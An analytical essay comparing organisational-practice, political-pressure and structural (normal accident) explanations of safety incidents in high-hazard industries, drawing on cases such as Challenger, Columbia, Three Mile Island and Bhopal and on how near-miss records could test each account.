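# Organisational practice and political pressure as explanations of safety incidents in high-hazard industries

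## What is being explained, and the rival explanations

In high-hazard industries, such as nuclear power, aviation, spaceflight, chemicals and offshore oil, a single failure can kill many people or poison a large area. After a serious incident, investigators can often name the part that broke. They find it much harder to agree on why the people in charge were running the system in a state where that part could break. Some blame the organisation's own habits, while others blame ministers, legislators, owners or customers who wanted output, speed or prestige. A third view is that certain systems will fail now and then whoever runs them.

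### Accidents, near-misses and incidents

An *accident* is an unwanted event that causes serious harm or loss. A *near-miss* is an event that could have become an accident but did not, because of chance or a late defence. An *incident* is any recorded safety event, whether accident or near-miss.

*Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a workbook by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives an example that illustrates the terms accident, near-miss and incident. A worker turns the wrong valve because the valves all look the same, and boiling water comes out. If it badly scalds a colleague, the event is an accident. If nobody is standing there, it is a near-miss. Either one becomes an incident once the supervisor logs it. If the worker closes the valve without telling anyone, the near-miss is never logged as an incident, so later counts of incidents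 leave it out.

Chance prevented an accident in that example. In other cases a late defence does, as when an airliner's crew puts out an engine fire. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, in *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004), lists such a fire as a "serious incident", along with near collisions and landings on occupied runways. Under the international rule, the difference between a serious incident and an accident "lies only in the result", in the wording that Malta's air accident bureau reprints in *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13* (ICAO is the UN's civil aviation agency).

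Official definitions differ, so an airline and a factory that were equally dangerous could report quite different counts. HSE's term "incident" excludes accidents but includes "undesired circumstances" in which nothing has gone wrong yet, such as untrained nurses lifting heavy patients. HSE also calls an event a near miss if it had the potential to injure, while the British aviation definition of a serious incident requires a high probability of an accident.

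### The three accounts

On the *practice account*, accidents come mainly from an organisation's own routines, culture, learning and information flow. The political scientist Scott Sagan described, without endorsing, the belief that organisations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties" (quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations*, 2019). Marcus and Nichols, in *On the Edge*, followed two nuclear power facilities over several years and concluded that organisations can drift towards disaster unless they keep enough attention, knowledge and money in the right places to learn from unusual events.

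On the *pressure account*, accidents come mainly from political or commercial pressure that favours output over safety. Staff may know the safe routine well, but someone with power over them wants the launch to go ahead, the electricity produced or the money saved. *Commercial pressure* comes from owners, customers, markets or rival firms. *Political pressure* comes from governments, legislators and others with power over the organisation. The term also covers weak oversight that a firm has won through political ties. *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, by the sociologist Perrow (2011), argued that private nuclear operators have the incentive and, often, the power to resist regulation, and that this often leads to *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

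On the *structural account*, complex and tightly coupled systems produce some accidents no matter how well they are run or how little pressure they are under. A system is complex if its parts can interact in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled if one failure spreads before anyone can step in. This is Perrow's best-known position, and he defended it in the same article, writing that some systems "are just too dangerous to exist".

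One author can hold two of the accounts at once. Each is a claim about what *mainly* produces accidents, so a finding that the organisation played some part hardly favours any of them. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, start from the premise that organisational factors contribute to almost all accidents.

"Political" can refer to a demand from outside an organisation, such as a legislature cutting its budget, or to a contest of interests inside it, between departments or factions. The sociologist Ron Westrum describes the inside kind in *Corporate Cultures as Precursors to Accidents*. In the organisations he calls pathological, fear and intimidation often reflect power struggles, and an employee who points out a hidden fault takes a personal risk. In bureaucratic ones, departments protect their turf. These contests determine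 whether a warning reaches anyone who can act on it, so they belong to the practice account, and "political pressure" here means only demands from outside.

Anyone sorting causes into internal and external has to say first which organisation they mean, though. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003 and killed its crew of seven, the investigating board blamed past decisions of "the White House, Congress, and NASA Headquarters", as quoted in the Space.com article *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. Headquarters is outside the shuttle programme but inside NASA, so its decisions could count as either internal or external.

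### What each account would have people do

If the practice account is right, money should go into training, routines and ways to report bad news. In *Notes toward a Theory of Accident Precursors and Catastrophic System Failure*, Robert Frosch of Harvard gives the example of navy crews on an aircraft carrier's flight deck, who drop their usual hierarchy during flight operations and give authority to whoever sees the problem.

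If the pressure account is right, that effort treats a symptom. A plant can retrain its operators after every near-miss and still have more near-misses if its owner keeps shrinking the maintenance crew. The remedy would be a regulator that does not answer to the people who want output, and safety budgets that those people cannot control. The United States took the first of these steps in 1975, when it gave nuclear safety to an independent agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and left the promotion of nuclear power to what became the Energy Department. But an example from Perrow suggests that formal independence is not enough when politicians can still threaten the regulator's budget. After the commission sharply increased its inspections in response to some embarrassing near-misses, Senator Pete Domenici, who had received large campaign donations from the industry, threatened to halve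 its budget unless it cut them back, and it did.

The structural account favours simplifying hazardous systems or doing without them. Frosch would first try to redesign a system to work without the components most likely to start an accident, and would strengthen it only where that is not feasible. Perrow asks whether society should permit some systems at all. On this view, training and honest inspectors would still prevent some accidents, but they could not prevent all of them.

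### Pressure acts through practice

If outside pressure causes accidents, it nearly always does so by changing what people inside the organisation do. This is the main difficulty in telling the political and organisational explanations apart. The chain runs from pressure to practice to the event to the report. Suppose an owner orders a plant to cut costs. The manager puts off labelling the valves and drops a check, and a worker opens the wrong valve. The supervisor may or may not report it. Someone who reads only the incident log will correctly find poor labelling and a missed check, and will conclude that the plant has bad routines, while someone who reads the financial accounts will correctly find the cut.

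CBS News' *Lots Of Shuttle Blame To Go Around* reports that Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the *Columbia* board, described a recurring pattern at NASA to a congressional committee. The agency changes its management after a tragedy, but budget pressure from Congress and the White House builds up over the following years, and it returns to less safe practices. In this account, political pressure makes incidents more likely by changing organisational practice. Practice can also deteriorate without that pressure, as when a crew skips a check without consequence and then skips it again. The log may look the same in both cases.

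Investigation guides can bias the conclusions before anyone has collected evidence. HSE gives excessive "production pressures" as one example of an underlying cause, but says that root causes are almost inevitably failures of management, organisation or planning. An investigator who follows that advice will tend to look no further than management. This is sensible for a small firm, which can change its routines but not its market. However, many such reports taken together will appear to support the organisational practice explanation even if pressure caused the incidents.

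### "Would it have happened without it?"

The usual test for whether something was a cause is counterfactual: would the event have happened without it? The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) has turned the question into a working definition, which it sets out in *Investigation report terminology*. A contributing factor is something that raised the risk and without which one of these would probably be true:

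- the occurrence would not have happened;
- its consequences would not have happened or would have been less serious;
- another contributing factor would not have happened or existed.

"Probably" means a likelihood of 66 per cent or more.

The last item on that list allows investigators to include pressure in their findings. *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations*, a longer ATSB research report, gives the example of a chain that starts with a shift roster and ends with a ship aground. Investigators judge each link separately, so they can include the roster in their findings even if they can't show directly that it caused the grounding. For years the bureau and its predecessor had required a certain or nearly certain connection between a factor and the occurrence itself. Because of this standard, their reports listed mostly technical faults and pilots' actions, and rarely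 anything about organisations.

A factor can pass a link-by-link test even when the event would more likely than not have happened without it. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the plant would have kept up its checks without the cost-cutting, and a 70 per cent chance that the checks would have prevented the release. Each link passes the bureau's 66 per cent threshold. But if the two judgements are independent and the cost-cutting worked only through the checks, the chance that the release would have been avoided without the cost-cutting is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. The bureau accepts this because its term is meant to describe how an occurrence developed as well as what produced the final event. But Australia's aviation regulator argued that 66 per cent was too low, and a Queensland coroner doubted that so precise a figure suited "the vagaries of human behaviour".

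The test also fails in some cases. ATSB imagines a train driver who arrives ten minutes late for work, so the train leaves late and hits a bus at a level crossing. The collision would not have happened if the driver had been on time, but the lateness did not make the journey more dangerous. The same can be true of old budget decisions. If a legislature had voted differently ten years ago, almost everything in the plant would now be different, including the particular accident it had. To support the pressure account, an investigator must show that the vote made the plant more dangerous.

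Overdetermination is a worse problem for this subject. If two hunters fire at the same moment and each shot is enough to kill, the victim would have died even if one of them had not fired, so neither shot is a cause under the test. The same problem arises at a plant whose slack habits and shrinking budget would each have left the valves unlabelled. The legal scholar R. W. Wright proposed counting a condition as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. Both shots then count as causes, as do both the habits and the budget. According to the bureau, this version of the test is more complex, does not solve every problem, and has not been widely used.

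Wright also observed that "the cause" usually means the cause that matters most for the purpose at hand. If so, the question of whether practice or pressure was *the* cause of one accident may have no answer. A better question is how many fewer incidents there would be, across many cases, if the pressure eased, and how many fewer if the organisation fixed its routines while the pressure continued.

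### Why near-misses, and what it takes to count them

Accidents are too rare for one plant's record to show whether pressure from its owners makes them more likely. A plant might expect one accident in ten years, or two if its owners press it hard. The chance of exactly one accident in the decade is about 37 per cent without the pressure and 27 per cent with it, so a decade with one accident would be only weak evidence that the pressure was absent.

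Accidents are rare, and hindsight makes them harder to explain. Perrow recounts that US inspectors gave a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia a clean bill of health soon after the company's plant in Bhopal, India, had leaked gas and killed thousands. Nine months later the West Virginia plant also had a leak, which put some 135 people in hospital. The inspectors returned and found "an accident waiting to happen". Perrow warns that almost anything can be declared the cause of an accident once it has occurred.

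Near-misses are far more common. In 1931 the American safety writer H. W. Heinrich put the ratio at 300 near-misses and 29 minor injuries to each major injury. Trade bodies still repeat this figure, as in Make UK's *3 steps to improve near miss reporting* (2024). The exact numbers are unreliable, but if the imaginary plant had 300 near-misses in an ordinary decade and 600 in a decade under pressure, chance alone could hardly hide the difference. Witnesses are also franker when nobody is hurt. HSE contrasts the worker who admits to turning the wrong valve with the one who says "I don't know how John was scalded". HSE's *Dangerous occurrences* explains that British law requires employers to report certain near-misses with a high potential for harm, partly so that regulators can learn from them.

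All this assumes that near-misses and accidents share their causes. Frosch offers a simple model in which they do, treating a machine or organisation as a branching tree whose links each fail with probability *p*. A string of connected failures is an accident, and a string that reaches the root is a catastrophe. Catastrophe becomes possible once *p* passes 1/(*z* − 1), where *z* is the number of links at each node. Around that threshold, small failures greatly outnumber large ones, a pattern that resembles Heinrich's. However, Frosch assumes a shared cause by giving every link the same *p*, and he says that the idea needs testing against real data. Westrum gives a reason to doubt the assumption. He argues that the best-run organisations tend to fail through design flaws that nobody imagined, and that such flaws can exist without any outward symptom. The near-miss log may therefore be empty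 before an accident of that kind.

Even where the assumption holds, a raw count can mislead. *Exposure* is the amount of activity in which an event could have happened, such as flights, reactor hours or turns of a valve. *Reporting probability* is the chance that an event that happened is recorded. On average, the number of near-misses in a log equals the exposure times the near-miss rate times the reporting probability. Suppose workers at a plant turn valves 10,000 times a year, one turn in 200 releases boiling water without hurting anyone, and workers report 40 per cent of the releases. The plant has 50 near-misses a year, and 20 are logged. Then the owner demands more output. One turn in 100 now goes wrong, and the workers, who have less time and more to fear, report only 20 per cent of the releases. The plant now has 100 near-misses a year, but still only 20 are logged. A flow meter that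 logged every release would show that near-misses had doubled.

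## How each theory says accidents come about

To interpret a count of near-misses, an investigator needs a theory of how ordinary work leads to an accident, because even a perfect count would not show what caused the near-misses. Sociologists, political scientists and engineers have proposed several, and the theories differ on where that process begins.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow developed *normal accident theory*, the basis of the structural account, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* argues that nothing people design, build and run is perfect, so equipment, procedures and operators all fail sometimes. Engineers add alarms, backups and buffers to catch these failures. Occasionally, though, two or more small failures interact in a way that designers did not foresee and training did not cover,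 and together they defeat the safeguards. The operators cannot make sense of what they see, and in a tightly coupled system they have no time to work it out.

Perrow describes a complex system as one whose parts sit close together, share connections and feed back into one another, and whose operators have to infer its state from indirect readings. In a tightly coupled system, steps cannot be delayed or reordered, there is little slack, and the only backups are those the designers built in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so its failure is easy to understand even if nobody can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find another teacher when one is absent. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

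Four failures occurred at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators would have handled any one of them easily. Together the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators cut back the high-pressure injection of water, as they had been trained to, which made things worse. The designers had not imagined that pockets of steam could give a false picture of the reactor. More than half the core melted, and Perrow thinks all of it might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

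Perrow calls this a *system accident* and says that such accidents are rare. Far more often, a single component or person fails and the damage follows in a predictable order. He regards these accidents as preventable, and counts the *Challenger* shuttle, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill among them. He therefore applies his structural account to only a few of the disasters that people associate with it. He blames the rest on production pressure, investigations that look no further than the operators, and owners who leave the public to bear the consequences of accidents.

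Pressure can also make system accidents more likely. Perrow says the purest kind happens without pressure, when nobody has done anything seriously wrong, but that hurried plants have more small failures and so more chances for them to interact. The effect could be large, because if failures are independent, doubling the chance of each one makes any given pair four times as likely to coincide.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that Perrow's classification does not match the accident record. He classes nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident in over sixty years and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he classes as fairly simple, has always been dangerous. Perrow can explain the mining record because he distinguishes between kinds of accident,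 and expects mines to have many component failures but few system accidents. This distinction is less help with weapons and aircraft, but it is hard to refute his theory with their low accident rates, because it predicts that accidents will be rare without saying how rare.

Their second objection is that Perrow rates whole industries when he should rate designs. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers made it loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Perrow agrees that air traffic control has become less tightly coupled, and he hopes that reactors might change similarly. But he points out that the safer designs often cost more to run. He says Canadian reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones and far less efficient. If so, complexity and coupling result partly from decisions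 to save money, and the structural explanation overlaps with the one based on commercial pressure.

### Warnings that nobody acts on

Practice theorists doubt that major accidents are so hard to foresee. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, traces the study of systemic failures to the sociologist Barry Turner's *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). Turner found "failures of foresight", in which people had overlooked early warnings of disasters because of their beliefs about the world and about which hazards mattered. He called the time when such warnings build up the *incubation period*.

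Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, names three ways an organisation can miss a warning: epistemic blind spots, risk denial and structural impediment. Roughly, people may fail to recognise the warning, they may recognise it but reject what it implies, or the organisation's structure may keep them from responding.

Turner and Perrow can disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen a particular accident. Leveson and colleagues point out that Perrow's system accidents differ from his component failure accidents only in whether people could have anticipated the sequence of failures. That is hard to judge fairly afterwards. Three of the four failures at Three Mile Island had happened before, so a follower of Turner could say that there had been warnings. Perrow would answer that nobody had reason to expect all four at once.

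### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began to study organisations that handled dangerous technology every day and almost never had a serious accident. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grid management. The psychologist Karl Weick worked with Roberts and developed the group's ideas further.

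They explained these records by how the organisations responded when something small went wrong. Several people check the same thing, so that if one makes a mistake, another notices. On an aircraft carrier, at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, which stops planes as they land, and a senior officer oversees them. Whoever notices a problem may act on it, and even the lowest-ranking seaman can call off a landing. Training makes these responses routine. Staff also treat small errors as information about what might go wrong next, which Weick and his co-authors called "preoccupation with failure".

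This research is partly a reply to a dilemma Perrow posed. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because there is no time to consult and only the people at the top can see the whole system, while complex systems need people on the spot who can work out what an unusual combination of failures means. Perrow thinks it is difficult, perhaps impossible, for an organisation to be centralised and decentralised at once. The high-reliability researchers think a strong shared culture makes it possible, because people can then act on their own and still do what central managers would have wanted.

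Leveson and colleagues argue that local authority is harder to make work than the aircraft carrier example suggests. A seaman on a carrier can stop a landing but cannot order one, and stopping is nearly always safe because the surrounding airspace is usually almost empty. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and cannot see enough of the system to know whether this will happen. There have been near-misses as a result. Local authority works best where designers have provided a safe state to fall back on.

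They also doubt that redundancy protects complex systems. Suppose three people check a setting and each misses one fault in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same fault once in a million times. But if a misprinted manual misleads all three one time in a thousand, the chance that they all miss a fault rises to about one in a thousand. Backups can also encourage people to take risks. The managers who launched *Challenger* in cold weather relied partly on a second rubber seal in the booster joint, which failed along with the first.

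A third complaint is that the research confuses reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification says, while a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part had worked as specified. The landing legs produced a false signal as they unfolded, which was normal, but the software treated it as a touchdown and shut off the engines. Checking that each part met its specification would not have prevented this. The same complaint applies to Perrow, who defines an accident as a kind of failure. The objection seems stronger against the theory's vocabulary than against what the Berkeley group observed, because a seaman who stops a landing that looks wrong is protecting safety whether or not any component has failed.

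A more serious problem is that the researchers picked organisations that already had good safety records, so they could not tell whether the same habits were just as common in organisations that had accidents. These organisations also had unusual advantages, including stable technology and nearly complete technical knowledge. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. Few people were pressing these organisations to put output ahead of safety, so their records provide little evidence about whether good practice survives such pressure.

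La Porte presented high reliability as rare and precarious, and called a 1996 article *High Reliability Organizations: Unlikely, Demanding and At Risk*. He and his colleague Paula Consolini also wrote that people in these organisations "fear being lulled" into thinking they have prepared for everything. These are fair replies to the charge of optimism, but they do not show that the habits caused the good records.

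Vaughan's 2024 article comes closer to a test, because she compares two agencies that were both short of government money. NASA lost two space shuttles, while American air traffic control stayed safe. She describes how controllers in the Boston area moved into a large new radar room in 2004, during a staffing shortage that followed years of budget cuts. They were used to sitting elbow to elbow, and in the new room they could not hear one another properly. But the Clinton administration had given controllers a legal right to a say in such changes, so they worked with managers to rearrange the room and redivide the airspace. In her view, this kind of negotiation keeps the system safe despite its poor funding. The comparison supports the practice account, though not conclusively. NASA was flying an experimental vehicle and the controllers were handling standard aircraft, so technology could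 explain part of the difference.

### How a departure from standards becomes normal

Vaughan explains how skilled people who follow the rules can still end up accepting a serious danger. In what she calls *normalization of deviance*, people gradually accept a departure from a safety standard because earlier departures did no harm. Her main case is the decision to launch *Challenger*, which she reconstructed from US National Archives records and interviews, but the steps are general. A part behaves in a way that its designers did not predict. Engineers study the problem and conclude that the risk is acceptable, and the next flight goes well. Their decision becomes a precedent, so when more damage appears, they compare it with what they accepted last time rather than with the original standard.

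Vaughan's *System Effects* describes three kinds of warning that fail to alarm people at the time. Some are mixed, as when a flight with damage is followed by one without, so the engineers think they have fixed the problem. Others are weak, because the circumstances seem too odd to recur. The third kind comes so often that people take the repetition as proof that the machine is working as expected.

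Safe flights provide some evidence of safety, but much less than people tend to think. The shuttle flew 24 times without a disaster before *Challenger*. If the true chance of disaster had been 1 in 1,000 per flight, the probability of 24 safe flights would have been about 98 per cent. If the chance had been 1 in 50, it would still have been about 62 per cent. The *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another, is only about 1.6. CAIB, the board that investigated the loss of *Columbia*, listed "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices" among NASA's failings.

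Normalization explains why the engineers kept going, but not why nobody above them stepped in. Vaughan attributes that to *structural secrecy*, in which the way an organisation divides up work and information hides the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight, even when nobody conceals anything. At NASA everyone knew about the damaged seals, but senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for their analysis, and each level of review passed its conclusions up to the next. The internal safety office depended on the agency for its money and authority. An outside safety panel was independent, but it visited too rarely to notice what the engineers had not flagged.

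Vaughan's theory also gives outside pressure a large role. NASA's leaders had persuaded Congress to approve the shuttle by promising that it would fly often enough to cover most of its own costs, but the agency never reached the launch rate its budget was based on. Over time, NASA's staff came to see keeping to the schedule as part of doing the job well, which Vaughan calls a *culture of production*. People in such a culture do not feel they are giving in to pressure when they decide not to delay a launch.

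Engineers cannot do without something very like normalization of deviance, which is a difficulty for the theory. Every shuttle mission had anomalies, and the engineers were right to accept most of them. NASA did stop flying when it saw a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct. Researchers cannot use the concept to tell in advance which accepted deviations are mistakes. To find out how dangerous it is to accept deviations, a researcher would have to count those that never led to harm as well as the two that destroyed shuttles.

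### Decisions under pressure

The simplest version of the pressure account explains accidents without referring to culture. In 1984 the regulation scholars Robert Kagan and John Scholz described the firm as an *amoral calculator*, which breaks a rule when it expects to gain more than it loses. Suppose that closing a plant for repairs would cost the owner $1 million, and staying open carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident. The accident would cost the owner $500 million and the neighbours a further $2 billion. The owner's expected loss from staying open is $500,000, which is less than the cost of closing, so the owner keeps the plant running. If the owner had to pay for all the damage, the expected loss would be $2.5 million, and closing for repairs would be cheaper.

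Perrow gives an example of costs passed to others in this way. A large reinsurance company found that it could make more money by moving premiums between currencies than by preventing claims. It hired more traders and employed fewer property inspectors. The remaining inspectors had too little time to judge risks properly and signed up dangerous buildings to bring in more premiums. Losses rose, but the currency profits more than covered them, while the public faced more fires and explosions.

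Vaughan rejects the amoral calculator as an explanation of *Challenger*. The press reported that managers had known the launch was risky and had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. She found in the archives that they had believed the risk was acceptable and had followed the rules. If she is right, heavier penalties would not have stopped them, because they thought they were complying. However, her evidence is about the people who made launch decisions. The legislators and agency heads who set the budget and promised the flight rate may have calculated as the theory describes.

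Sagan brought politics into the theory in a different way, through group interests. His 1993 study of accidents and near-misses with American nuclear weapons compared normal accident theory with high-reliability theory, whose researchers had assumed that leaders and staff agree on safety as a goal. According to Perrow's summary, Sagan found that group interests within and among the organisations that ran the arsenal had made training ineffective, prevented people from learning from accidents and sometimes led them to the wrong lessons. Sagan developed the idea in a 1994 article, *Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability*. Perrow welcomed the emphasis on group interests as another reason why accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable.

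Sagan's theory only partly supports the pressure account, because it includes rivalry inside an organisation, which belongs to the practice account. If a study counts both internal rivalry and outside demands as "politics", its results cannot show whether protecting an organisation from outside demands would make it safer.

### Wrongful launches and wrongful delays

An agency that controls a dangerous technology can approve a launch that it should have stopped (a type I error) or hold back one that would have been safe (a type II error). *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) builds a theory of organisational reliability that includes both errors, and applies it to NASA before and after the accident. It argues that political demands can shift an agency from avoiding wrongful launches to avoiding wrongful delays. These demands conflict. According to the publisher's summary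 of Heimann, in *The control of the use of beneficial but potentially dangerous technologies*, politicians tell agencies not to hold up important technology and also to make sure that no major accident happens.

Heimann built on the political scientist Martin Landau's work on redundancy in government. To see why the arrangement of reviewers matters, suppose that each reviewer wrongly approves 10 per cent of unsafe launches and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

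| Approval needed from | Unsafe launches that go ahead | Safe launches held back |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two reviewers | 1% | 19% |
| A single reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Either of two reviewers | 19% | 1% |

Suppose an agency requires two reviewers to approve each launch, and drops one of them after being criticised for delays. Delays to safe launches fall by about half, and everyone can see the improvement. An unsafe launch is now ten times as likely to go ahead, even though nobody has become careless or broken a rule. Few launches are unsafe, so years may pass before anyone notices the added risk.

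In this model, political demands for speed lead the agency to exchange one kind of error for the other, whereas cutting the money for tests makes the reviewers less accurate, so both kinds of error can rise. More money for tests can reduce both. If better testing halved each reviewer's error rates, the agency that requires both approvals would let through 0.25 per cent of unsafe launches and hold back just under 10 per cent of safe ones. Wilkinson likewise reports, in a short digest of research on NASA for the Oxford Review, that better resources help an organisation manage both kinds of error.

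### Regulatory capture

A regulator is supposed to stop owners from making the amoral calculator's choice, but a captured regulator may let them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A firm gains a lot from a lenient rule, while each person living near its plant bears only a small part of the extra risk, so the firm has more reason to lobby. It can also influence the regulator through legislators who control the regulator's budget, as in Perrow's example of Senator Domenici and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Inspectors then visit less often or overlook small violations, and managers learn that they can neglect safety without punishment.

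Regulators can also be lenient without being captured. They depend on firms for technical information, much as NASA's senior reviewers depended on the project engineers, so an honest regulator may believe that a dangerous plant is safe. Structural secrecy, rather than political influence, would then explain the leniency. The case for capture would be stronger if regulators treated firms with strong political ties more leniently than equally dangerous firms with weaker ties.

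### Drifting towards the boundary

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a model that connects pressure with practice. In his model, work has three boundaries, beyond which the firm goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unbearable, or accidents happen. Managers who need to save money push the work away from bankruptcy, and workers looking for easier ways to do the job move it away from exhaustion. Both movements tend to carry the work towards the accident boundary. Nobody can see that boundary clearly, so when a saving does no harm, there seems to have been room to spare.

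In a review of accident theories, SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, adds to this model that several groups in a complex organisation may drift more or less independently. In Rasmussen's analysis of the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry disaster, for example, different people made decisions about ship design, the harbour, cargo loading and the timetable. Each decision could look correct to the person who made it, but none of them knew how their choices would interact. When a system has drifted this far, a small error can start a disaster, and without that error, another would probably have started it.

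In this model, workers who save themselves effort will drift towards the boundary even if nobody is cutting the budget, so drift alone is not evidence of outside pressure. Pressure makes the drift faster, and the organisation's practice determines whether it notices in time. Budget cuts may also weaken that practice, since Marcus and Nichols found that learning from unusual events takes resources. A manager who cuts the staff who investigate such events speeds up the drift and makes it harder to see.

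Leveson and colleagues used a computer model to estimate how schedule pressure would affect NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. The model covered everyone from Congress down to the engineers. In the model, attempts to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because hurried work had to be redone, and made the design much less safe. Emphasising safety early in the programme improved both the schedule and the budget. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they surprised NASA's managers, which suggests that some managers who push for speed misjudge what they will gain.

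### Can evidence count against these theories?

Leveson and colleagues complain that there is no agreed way to settle the dispute between normal accident theory and high-reliability theory. They ask whether a plane crash shows that Perrow is right, or whether the long decline in crashes shows that the high-reliability researchers are. Sagan's nuclear near-misses are just as ambiguous, because they could mean either that the United States was lucky or that its defences worked.

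In a footnote to *Normal Accidents*, Perrow admitted that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled some systems were partly from how often they had accidents, which would make the theory circular. He said others would have to test the scheme on new systems and with stricter measures. In his encyclopedia entry, he reports that Wolf and Berniker did this for the petroleum industry in 1999 and that their results support the theory. Their study suggests that the circularity can be fixed, at least for one industry.

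Practice theories are at least as open to the charge that they cannot be proved wrong. If an organisation counts as highly reliable only until it has an accident, no accident can count against high-reliability theory. Turner's approach has a similar weakness, since an investigator who looks hard enough can probably find a missed warning in the files of any large plant. Perrow notes that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame them, and that nobody then examines the plants that had both conditions and no accident. High-reliability research has the opposite gap, because it looked only at organisations with good records.

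Leveson and colleagues propose an alternative that treats safety as a problem of control, in which accidents happen because someone failed to enforce a necessary limit on how the system behaves. After any accident, an analyst can name a limit that nobody enforced, so this theory too may fit every accident, whatever its cause. The amoral calculator explanation has the same problem if the analyst's only evidence of what the decision-maker expected to gain is the decision itself.

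All these theories are easier to test if researchers take their measurements before they know which plants had accidents. They could score complexity and coupling from design documents, practice from audits and maintenance records, and pressure from budgets, production targets and political ties. The sample would have to include both plants that later had accidents and plants that did not.

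## What each explanation predicts about near-misses

The practice, pressure and structural accounts predict different things about when and where near-misses happen and who knew of the danger beforehand. If researchers write those predictions down before looking at the record, they can test the accounts against it. Theorists have written much more about accidents than about near-misses, so most entries in the table below follow from their theories without appearing in them. An entry marked "stated" is one that an author sets out directly, though usually for accidents. Applying it to near-misses assumes that both have the same causes.

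| | Practice account | Pressure account | Structural account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Near-misses follow exposure | They cluster before deadlines, budget votes or elections | They follow exposure |
| Trend | Slow upward drift (stated) | A step when the pressure changes | Flat unless the design changes |
| After the pressure lifts | They persist | They fall quickly | No change |
| Place | Units with poor habits | Units under the most pressure | Complex, tightly coupled systems (stated) |
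| Warnings | People missed them or did not pass them up (stated) | People at the top knew and overruled them | Nobody could have recognised them (stated) |
| Paperwork | Departures that nobody saw as departures (stated) | Knowing violations and waivers (stated) | Ordinary minor faults (stated) |
| Combination of faults | Familiar and repeated | Familiar and repeated | Novel, unforeseen and seldom repeated (stated) |

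### When and where near-misses happen

If deadlines, budget votes or elections make people take risks, near-misses should cluster in the weeks before them. If the cause is an organisation's habits or the complexity of its technology, near-misses should rise and fall with the amount of work, so a quarter of the year's flights should produce roughly a quarter of its near-misses. Raw counts cannot distinguish between these explanations, because many plants do more work before a deadline, which would raise the count in either case.

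Political pressure can cause near-misses that are spread evenly over time. Leveson and colleagues recount that before the loss of *Columbia*, NASA gave all its shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a deadline for completing the International Space Station. A countdown like that puts pressure on people every day, so it could raise the number of near-misses for months without producing a cluster at the end. Bad planning can also produce a cluster just before a deadline, because an organisation that plans badly will leave the hardest work until the last weeks, whoever set the deadline.

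The trend row contrasts gradual increases in near-misses with sudden ones. Vaughan argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that if the damage to the shuttle's boosters had appeared all at once, or on every flight from a common cause, NASA's engineers would have had a signal strong enough to challenge their belief that the risk was acceptable. Because the damage built up gradually, they had no such signal. So on the practice account, near-misses should increase gradually, with no obvious starting date. On the pressure account, they should jump soon after a budget cut or a new production target takes effect. This contrast does not always separate the two explanations, because a budget can shrink by 2 per cent a year and a plant's habits can get worse in a month if its best supervisor retires.

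Near-misses are more informative when pressure eases. If a legislature restores a budget or drops a deadline, the pressure account predicts that near-misses per hour of work will soon fall. The practice account predicts no such fall, because more money would not by itself undo precedents like those *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) traces at NASA. But pressure can also do lasting damage, since a plant that has lost its experienced maintenance crew cannot replace it in a few weeks. A quick fall is therefore good evidence for the pressure account, but a rate that does not fall is consistent with both.

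A company that runs ten plants under one rulebook illustrates the place row. The practice account predicts most near-misses at the plants with the worst habits, even if head office presses all ten equally. The pressure account predicts them at the plants where the targets are hardest to meet. The structural account predicts them at the plants with the most complex and tightly coupled designs.

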